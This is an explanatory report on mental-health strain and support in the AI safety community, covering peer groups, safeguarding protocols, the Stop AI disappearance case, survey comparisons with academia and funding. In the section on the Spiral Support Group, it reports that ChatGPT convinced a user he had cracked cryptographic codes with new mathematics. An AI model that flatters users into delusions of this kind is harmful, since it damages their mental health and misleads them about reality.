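PauseAI shares information only with those who need it, but it may act without a person's consent if there is a risk of serious harm, a crime or a danger to a minor. It also warns that it can't always guarantee anonymity at small events, where others may guess who is involved. Stating these limits may discourage some people from talking, but a volunteer who promised secrecy and then had to call an ambulance would do more damage.

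The rules are stricter for under-18s, who need written consent from a parent or guardian to attend in person or be photographed. Adults should avoid being alone with a minor in an isolated place and may not message one privately unless a parent or guardian knows. Leaders must report any harm to a minor immediately, even if the minor objects.

Before each event, organisers also assess the risks, brief volunteers and choose a quiet space for anyone who needs it. The quiet space is probably the most useful of these measures for someone overwhelmed by fear during a talk on extinction.

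Otherwise the protocol deals mainly with harm that one person does to another. The safeguarding contact can respond with anything from an informal reminder to a permanent ban, but these measures don't help a volunteer who has stopped getting out of bed. The contact can also refer people to crisis lines and medical services and checks on them afterwards, but the protocol never mentions suicide or despair about AI. Organisers are expected to read it, but it doesn't describe any practice or training. PauseAI could fill much of this gap by adding a page on what to say to a member who has lost hope and whom to call in each country.

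### The Stop AI case

In November 2025 the campaign group Stop AI had to deal with the decline of Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old electrical technician who had founded it with Guido Reichstadter in 2024. Both had been in PauseAI, but they wanted to break the law in nonviolent protests, and Elmore told Goldman that she had "kicked them out".

Kirchner had often publicly committed to nonviolence, and friends believed him. They also found him hot-headed and thought he was strained by his belief that AI would soon end human life. He talked about the possibility that it would kill his sister. One friend sometimes advised him to tone things down and take a breath.

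Members said that Kirchner argued with them on Sunday 16 November over the wording for a demonstration and left the meeting. Matthew Hall, the group's newly elected leader, said that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. According to Hall, Kirchner was apologetic the next day but said he had given up on nonviolence. Members called the police, without result. The group expelled Kirchner and handled the matter privately for a few days.

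He then missed a court hearing over an earlier protest. On Friday 21 November, members found his home unlocked and empty, with his phone and laptop inside. They alerted the police and the major AI companies and published a statement saying that he might be "a danger to himself or others". Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reproduces the statement. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside.

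Accounts of the danger differ. Stop AI said in its statement that it knew of no specific threat, but the police said callers had reported a threat to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* says the group's statement described Kirchner trying to buy weapons, whereas Hall said in an interview only that he had worried about what the money was for. Kirchner has not publicly given his own account.

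According to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, Hall spent two and a half weeks searching the Bay Area's hills and alleys, afraid that Kirchner would hurt someone or come to harm. An adviser to the group wrote of feeling responsible for not foreseeing that Kirchner might act this way. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and in July Kahan (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site ynet, described him as missing.

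It is unclear from these reports why Kirchner disappeared or what part his beliefs about AI played. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can breed resentment.

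The case does show how hard the job is for friends. Kirchner's friends noticed the strain and talked to him about it. Once they feared for other people's safety, they warned those people, although the publicity was bound to hurt the group. But the person managing the situation was the one Kirchner had allegedly hit. Someone outside the leadership, with no part in the quarrel, might have been better placed to ask him how he was and persuade him to see a doctor, though nobody can know whether he would have agreed.

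A group has to protect its members from violence, but expelling someone can also do harm, because it may cut them off from most of the people who would notice if they got worse. Under PauseAI's protocol, the safeguarding contact can ban a person, but the protocol doesn't specify who, if anyone, should stay in touch afterwards. A group could give that task to one willing friend, never the person who was hurt, and tell the friend when to call the police or a crisis service.

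A later case shows the limits of moderation. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man over an attempted firebombing of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Stop AI, the man had once asked on its public forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting after someone answered with a firm yes. That answer was right for the forum, but a private message asking why he wanted to know might have revealed more. According to PauseAI, he had also posted 34 messages on its Discord server in two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. Both groups said he had never been a member.

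### Privacy in a small field

After the attack, his old Discord posts appeared in the news. A journalist, an employer or a stranger may one day read what people write about their despair on a public server.

A closed group is more private, but its confidentiality depends on members keeping their word. A peer who repeats what someone said can at worst lose their place in the group, whereas a therapist could lose their licence. Because a peer in AI safety may also be a colleague or a future funder, small circles can copy Rethink Wellbeing's practice of separating colleagues by asking for employers' names before the first meeting. Managers should not join groups with people they manage, even if they get on well.

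Staff at AI companies may also be unable to explain what frightened them without revealing confidential work. They can talk about how they feel without describing the project, as the climate circle's rules suggest for world events. Concerns that require the details are better discussed with a lawyer or a therapist.

### Screening, and care for the volunteers

The Spiral Support Group is a useful comparison for how to admit people and moderate a group. It is a Discord community for people whose chatbots drew them into delusions, and for their families. It does not claim to offer therapy. One member had spent three weeks believing ChatGPT's claim that he had cracked cryptographic codes with new mathematics. Harrison Dupré reported in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* that the group grew from four people to nearly 200 in 2025.

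Joining was easier at first, and several people still in crisis got in. They posted long, often AI-generated messages about their delusions, or argued that the delusions were real. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before letting them in, and new members write an introduction explaining why they came.

The group also gave families their own channels, because a woman whose husband is delusional may find it traumatic to read messages from someone who half believes a similar delusion. Most other channels and one weekly call are open to everyone. If a member relapses and leaves, the moderators follow up to tell them they can return.

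An AI risk group could copy much of this. In a short call before the first meeting, a facilitator could explain what the group can't do and direct someone in crisis to better help. Campaigners and people who want a rest from the subject might be better off in separate rooms. The group could also check on members who miss meetings, which forums and therapist lists don't do.

But the Spiral Support Group's aim of breaking people out of a belief doesn't carry over to groups for people worried about AI risk, because fear of an AI catastrophe is not a delusion, and many experts share it. Someone afraid of extinction may also become more convinced after meeting dozens of others with the same fear. In the Spiral Support Group, a member may have been told by a chatbot that he alone can make some great discovery, so meeting dozens of people who heard the same thing is evidence against it.

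A good moderator in the group can also end up with a heavy burden. While her son, who was in crisis, screamed in the basement at night, one mother sat at the top of the stairs texting suicide hotlines and a moderator known as Dex. Harrison Dupré describes how much this helped her. Dex was himself going through a divorce after his wife's delusions, and said that helping others was partly "wish fulfillment" because he was still looking for something that would get through to his wife.

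A volunteer who shares the members' troubles understands them well but may find it hard to stop helping. In AI risk groups, the facilitator probably reads the same news as the members and may be just as frightened by it. Two facilitators can share the work and check on each other, and a group can agree not to message them at night, when members can call a crisis line instead. Volunteers also need permission to leave. The Advisory Service closed after most of its volunteers took new jobs, and a member who depends on one person can lose that support just as suddenly. Fixed end dates, like those of the CBT Lab and Filmer's later crews, let facilitators stop without abandoning anyone and remind members to keep other people in their lives.

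## Why need and use do not match, and whether support should be specific to AI risk

In August 2026, after EA Forum members had discussed Greenberg's survey and how common strain seems to be in AI safety, a coach with a decade in effective altruism posted there, puzzled that so few people sought coaching. The coach counted 80 providers on the Navigator's list and 122 members in a chat channel for EA coaches and therapists, but in nearly five years of coaching had received only about a dozen enquiries from the community outside conferences. Fewer than half of those people became clients.

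A dozen enquiries in five years could still be consistent with substantial demand. It is about 2.4 a year, and if all 80 listed providers got that many, they would receive about 190 a year between them, which isn't negligible when AI safety organisations employ roughly 1,100 people full-time. The coach also admitted to a low-pressure approach to business and didn't count enquiries made at conferences. Some other helpers had more demand than they could meet. Whestler's preferred therapists had no openings, and in 2023 the CBT Lab had about seven applicants for every place.

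### Why people may not ask for help

Rethink Wellbeing thinks many people don't know about its course. Its operations lead wrote in the same discussion that reach is now the main limit on the CBT Lab. The staff advertise on forums, in chat channels and through organisations where they already know someone, but they struggle to reach the others. Rethink Wellbeing has an interest in attracting applicants, but the 2021 survey fits its explanation, since only 27% of respondents had heard of the Navigator. Few of the organisations providing support knew what the others were doing either, so Rootenberg, Roy-Stang and colleagues (2024) published a spreadsheet of them in *Mapping the EA Psychology/Mental Health Space*.

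Knowing about a service is not always enough. The AI safety writer who began the August discussion knew of both the Navigator and the Psychiat-List, but had not found them very helpful when looking for a therapist. The coach who wrote *knowing too much alone* doubts that more general mental-health messages would achieve much, because the community has already had plenty. The coach thinks people need help that doesn't begin with an hour of explanation. That can't fully explain the gap between need and use, though, because the coach with a dozen enquiries has been around EA for ten years and presumably needs less explained than most.

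People may also avoid support because they fear for their careers. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the common reasons PhD students don't seek help, along with money, lack of time and not knowing what is available. *Factors associated with the mental health of early‐career dementia researchers* describes how young academics similarly worry about appearing unable to cope. Someone on a three-month AI safety fellowship will soon need a reference, and may know the people who decide on their next grant. But in the 2021 EA survey only 17% said stigma held them back at least moderately, so this fear probably explains only a minority of cases.

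Lack of time is another plausible reason, since the most common complaint in Greenberg's survey was trouble switching off from work. Someone who already works every evening would probably find it hard to fit in a course that takes four to five hours a week.

The strain may also seem too ordinary to need help. Very few of Greenberg's respondents seemed to have a clinical disorder, and a person who answers messages at midnight may see that as part of the job. Cactus Communications' *CACTUS Mental Health Survey Report 2020* covers 13,000 researchers in more than 160 countries. When asked why they would not seek professional help, over half of the respondents from Asian countries said they should manage work pressures alone because these were part of academic life. *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction* (Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues, 2022) reports that 40% of 222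 doctoral researchers in Berlin wanted psychological support or were already getting it. Another 39% said they would like it but didn't need it yet.

The gap between need and use is common in academia. Satinsky and colleagues cite studies in which only about a quarter of PhD students with mental-health problems were in treatment. It therefore doesn't take a special explanation for coaches to hear from few people in AI safety. Some of the people under strain are probably getting help elsewhere. About three quarters of respondents to the 2021 EA survey had tried psychotherapy, and the AI safety writer had the impression that many organisations in the field offer good mental-health benefits. People who see a therapist through their employer's insurance may never contact an EA coach.

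No known survey has asked AI safety workers why they went without help. The best-supported explanations so far are that many people haven't heard of the services and that many don't think their strain is serious enough.

### The comparison with academia

A commenter called Bene, who does not work in AI safety, questioned whether the field is unusually hard on people. He had a chatbot collect figures on early-career academics and set them beside Greenberg's. The two groups looked similar.

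| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Academic figure | Who the academic figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% | 78% | PhD students with work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% | PhD students with frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 39% or 17% | Postdocs or PhD students above a screening threshold |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% | Doctoral researchers who were severely lonely |
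| Depression (Greenberg's list added hopelessness) | 29% | 27% or 24% | Postdocs or PhD students above a screening threshold |
| Considered leaving (or, in Greenberg's survey, cutting back) | 45% | 51% | Postdocs who considered leaving over work-related mental health |

Bene concluded that AI safety may have recreated a familiar workplace, with long hours, poor boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers. He accepted that facing a possible catastrophe must explain part of the strain. But he called that explanation "flattering", because it attributes people's distress to the importance of their work, and he thought they might believe it too readily. If ordinary working conditions explain most of the problem, the field should try boring, established remedies before building its own.

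The chatbot got one source wrong, crediting the postdocs' 39% and 27% to a survey of 7,600 postdocs by the journal *Nature*. Those figures come from *Examining the associations between mental health, life balance, work-method autonomy* (Lo, Park and colleagues, 2024), which is based on a 2022 survey of 117 postdocs in Massachusetts. That survey used two questions for anxiety and two for depression. The figure of 51% who had considered leaving does come from the *Nature* survey, which the journal ran in the first year of the pandemic.

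The columns also measure different things, which is a bigger difficulty. Greenberg's respondents ticked items on a list, so a person with mild worries could tick anxiety. Most of the academic studies counted only people who scored above a threshold. The 78% comes from an earlier *Nature* survey, in which PhD students ranked their concerns, according to Inside Higher Ed. A student can worry about work–life balance without working long hours. The loneliness figure is from Berlin in January and February 2021, during a strict lockdown.

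Results for anxiety also depend heavily on the questionnaire and the sample. Lo and colleagues found anxiety symptoms in 39% of their postdocs, while Naumann and colleagues found that 4% of their doctoral researchers exceeded the threshold. The 17% is an average of nine studies whose results ranged from 4% to 49%, so almost any rate in AI safety could match some academic figure.

Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues (2026) have since published better figures for academics in *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers*, which pooled data on 138,446 people, nearly all of them doctoral students. About 30% had elevated symptoms of depression, and about 30% had elevated symptoms of anxiety. Few people in Greenberg's survey seemed to have either disorder, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people who work on catastrophic risks are in better mental health than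 doctoral students, because a high score on a questionnaire isn't a diagnosis. Satinsky and colleagues note that screening questionnaires find about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do.

Dreisoerner and colleagues also found that average severity varied with how researchers recruited people. On a scale from 0 to 100, it was 36 in convenience samples, which take whoever is easy to reach, and about 18 points lower in studies that sampled at random or surveyed everyone. Greenberg's survey and the Massachusetts one relied on volunteers, so both probably overstate how common the problems are.

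Bene's comparison doesn't show that AI safety workers are worse off than young academics. It also can't show that the two groups suffer for the same reasons, because two fields can have the same rate of anxiety from different causes. Similar rates to academia's are not reassuring, because Dreisoerner and colleagues put depressive symptoms among early-career researchers at two to three times the rate for people of the same age, and anxiety symptoms at three to five times.

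### Short fellowships and insecure work

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same table. Academia has low pay, too many PhDs and little job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. The commenter argued that if AI safety workers report similar or worse rates without those pressures, the work itself must be adding a burden.

That argument holds only if AI safety jobs are fairly secure, and many aren't. MATS (2026), a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, advertised a ten-week autumn fellowship. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, for people entering AI policy, lasted three months. The safety fellowship that OpenAI (2026) announced in April runs for just under five months. A postdoc's contract is insecure too, but usually lasts a year or more.

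Getting in is also hard. According to Bene, MATS accepted about 15% of applicants in 2024 and more recently between 4% and 7%. About three quarters of its fellows now continue into an extension of six to twelve months, and then have to find something else. When MATS followed up one group of 18 people five months after their extension, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, about three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed.

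MATS pays $5,000 a month and covers housing and meals. That annual rate of $60,000 is slightly more than most of the Massachusetts postdocs earned in 2022, even before counting the free housing. Bene conceded the point about pay and based his argument on insecurity.

His evidence that people circulate from one temporary post to another is weaker. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traced 647 alumni of nine fellowships and found that 139 (21.5%) had done another fellowship at some point, but only 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards. Some of the others may have lived on short grants instead. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni stay in AI safety, but they could be in permanent jobs or on a string of grants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* advises caution about a similar 80% figure for several programmes combined, and suggests that short or remote fellowships may keep fewer people.

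A count of people with secure jobs would help. 80,000 Hours has collected information on people interested in the field since 2024 through *Fill out this census*, but as far as Bene could tell, it has not published totals by type of employment.

### What working on catastrophe may add

The case that AI risk imposes a special burden rests mostly on observations by therapists and organisers. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* is by a psychotherapist who treats people in the field and believes several of their problems are highly specific to it. The therapist sees these clients every week and also earns a living from treating them. Therapists who spoke to Rodriguez before her 80,000 Hours interview with Greenberg described clients who were in a constant, low-level state of emergency, compulsively checked the news and felt they could not slow down.

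*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that burnout usually comes from a lack of hope rather than from overwork. It says people lose hope when they do work they don't expect to succeed and believe that failure means death. If that is right, shorter hours won't help much. The article tells readers to assess honestly whether their work might help, and to stop if the chance is too low. That could be a relief to someone on a hopeless project, but depression makes it hard to judge whether a project is hopeless.

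An organiser who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety groups in the San Francisco Bay Area, saw both kinds of cause in one resident of a summer programme there. The resident burned out quickly, and workload alone didn't seem to explain it. They already had trouble separating work from private life, and being surrounded by AI safety people made that harder. A programme manager told the organiser that burnout can be high even among people who work moderate hours, because there is always a reason to continue when the work might prevent extinction.

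On this view, the two sides are closer together. Many people find it hard to stop thinking about work, but a belief about extinction can make the problem harder to treat. A manager at an accountancy firm can truthfully tell an employee that a report can wait until Monday, but an employee in AI safety may not believe it.

Status is also a factor. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that people in communities like this can end up competing over who pushes themselves hardest. Rodriguez said she had always believed she worked long hours to have an impact, but on reflection she also wanted her manager and peers to admire her. This supports Bene's suspicion that the noble explanation is incomplete.

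A first step would be to give AI safety workers the questionnaires that researchers already use with academics, and to report the results separately for people in secure and insecure jobs. If those with permanent contracts were nearly as distressed as those on ten-week fellowships, job insecurity would look less important. Someone in the August discussion also asked what distinguishes the respondents who reported the fewest difficulties, but nobody there had the data to answer.

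### Groups, general services or better jobs

If the burden is special, people in the field need helpers who understand it. The AI safety writer proposed a vetted network of therapists with experience of AI safety clients, and a version of the CBT groups designed for the field. A commenter who works in mental health liked the idea of specialist clinicians but thought staff shortages and burnout among providers made providing them nearly impossible for now. They favoured training lay people, which is close to what the CBT Lab does.

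If the strain is mostly ordinary, people can use general services, and MentNav has already moved in that direction. A therapist doesn't need to understand AI forecasts to help someone who feels like an impostor or can't take a weekend off. This would also ease the shortage, because there are far more general therapists than therapists who know the field. The risk is that people will have the same experience as Whestler, whose therapist had nothing to say in two sessions.

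Bene would start by changing the jobs. He argued that a change to how funders and programmes structure early careers can be made once and affects everyone who enters, while individual support has to grow with every new worker. He thinks such changes are easier to adopt while a field is young. Longer contracts are the obvious option, but on a fixed budget they mean fewer places, so some applicants who would have had an insecure job would not get one at all.

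Other changes are easier. The writer suggested training managers to support their staff, and no longer rewarding people socially for being "hardcore". One commenter proposed that new staff write down their limits on hours and time off before they start, and show the plan to their manager, so that nobody wonders later why they are pulling back. The organiser at Constellation heard junior people complain of unclear expectations and poor communication from senior colleagues, problems that cause anxiety in any field.

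Research on academics gives this approach some support. Lo and colleagues found that the Massachusetts postdocs who had more control over the boundary between work and private life felt their lives were better balanced. Each extra point on a five-point scale of life balance went with about 70% lower odds of depressive symptoms and 45% lower odds of anxiety symptoms. Naumann and colleagues found less burnout in structured doctoral programmes than among people doing individual doctorates. Both studies questioned people only once, so depression may be making people's lives feel unbalanced instead of the other way round.

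The commenter who defended tailored support pointed out that academia is not much of a model, because universities have known about the problem for decades without solving it. Bene agreed that universities had done badly, but replied that AI safety could still learn from what they had tried. Dreisoerner and colleagues want both structural reforms and support services for early-career researchers. The same combination makes sense here, because reforms such as better contracts take time and people who are already struggling need help sooner.

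Peer groups focused on AI have a narrower role in that combination. They are most useful to people whose trouble is the fear itself, or who have nobody to tell about it. Someone whose trouble is a bad manager may enjoy the company, but the group won't fix the problem at work.

### Lost output and money

The AI safety writer used Fable 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, to estimate roughly how much output the field loses to the strain. The estimate was 6% to 7% of the field's total output, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 3% and 13%. The writer only skimmed the model's report but found the conclusion reasonable, and guessed that the real loss is larger.

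A 6% to 7% loss of output among about 1,100 full-time workers equals the work of 66 to 77 people. In Greenberg's survey, 52% said their difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately. If each of them lost an eighth of their output and nobody else lost any, the total loss would be 6.5%. The published results don't show how much anyone lost, so the estimate could easily be wrong. Every workforce also loses some output to stress, so better support could recover only part of the total.

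One commenter argued that believing the stakes are enormous makes people anxious but also leads them to change careers and work hard. A calculation that counts only the anxiety leaves out this extra work.

The writer then guessed, using self-described "fake math", that the field should pay at least millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions, to reduce the loss by one percentage point. One point is the work of about 11 full-time people. If the benefit lasted a year, $1 million would be about $90,000 per person, which is plausible. At $10 million, it would be about $900,000 per person, and hiring more people would almost certainly be cheaper.

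The argument doesn't depend on those numbers. Funders spend heavily on bringing people into AI safety, and both the writer and the organiser at Constellation think funders should care as much about whether those people can stay. New recruits are easier to count in a report to donors than people who remain well and useful for five years.

For new projects, the writer suggested trying Coefficient Giving's request for proposals or the EA Infrastructure Fund, which has already funded the CBT Lab. People seeking a grant for something else could ask for extra money for mental-health support for themselves or their staff. That may be the easiest route for a small organisation, because nobody has to start a new service.

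### People outside the field

Nearly everyone in the August discussion was thinking of people who work in AI safety or want to, and hardly anyone mentioned frightened members of the public. In October, Coleman (2026) reported in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that therapists were seeing more people with anxiety about AI. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, said such fears had become a regular part of her working day, even with clients who don't work in technology. The article doesn't give a count of clients, and Silicon Valley is not typical. Still, frightened members of the public have no AI safety employer who might improve their working conditions.

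One comment under *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* mentions people who know about the danger but are in no position to help reduce it. Most of the remedies in the forum discussion would not help them. Longer fellowships and better managers, for example, are irrelevant to a nurse who lies awake over AI. The argument that support protects research output gives funders no reason to pay for the nurse's help, because the nurse does no AI safety research. The CBT Lab may not accept the nurse either, since it looks for "ambitious altruists". The comparison with academics doesn't apply if the nurse's job has nothing to do with AI and the fear comes entirely from the news. The nurse can still turn to a doctor, a general therapist or a sharing circle that takes anyone. Finding a therapist who has heard of AI risk may matter more to the nurse than to a researcher whose colleagues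 already know about it.
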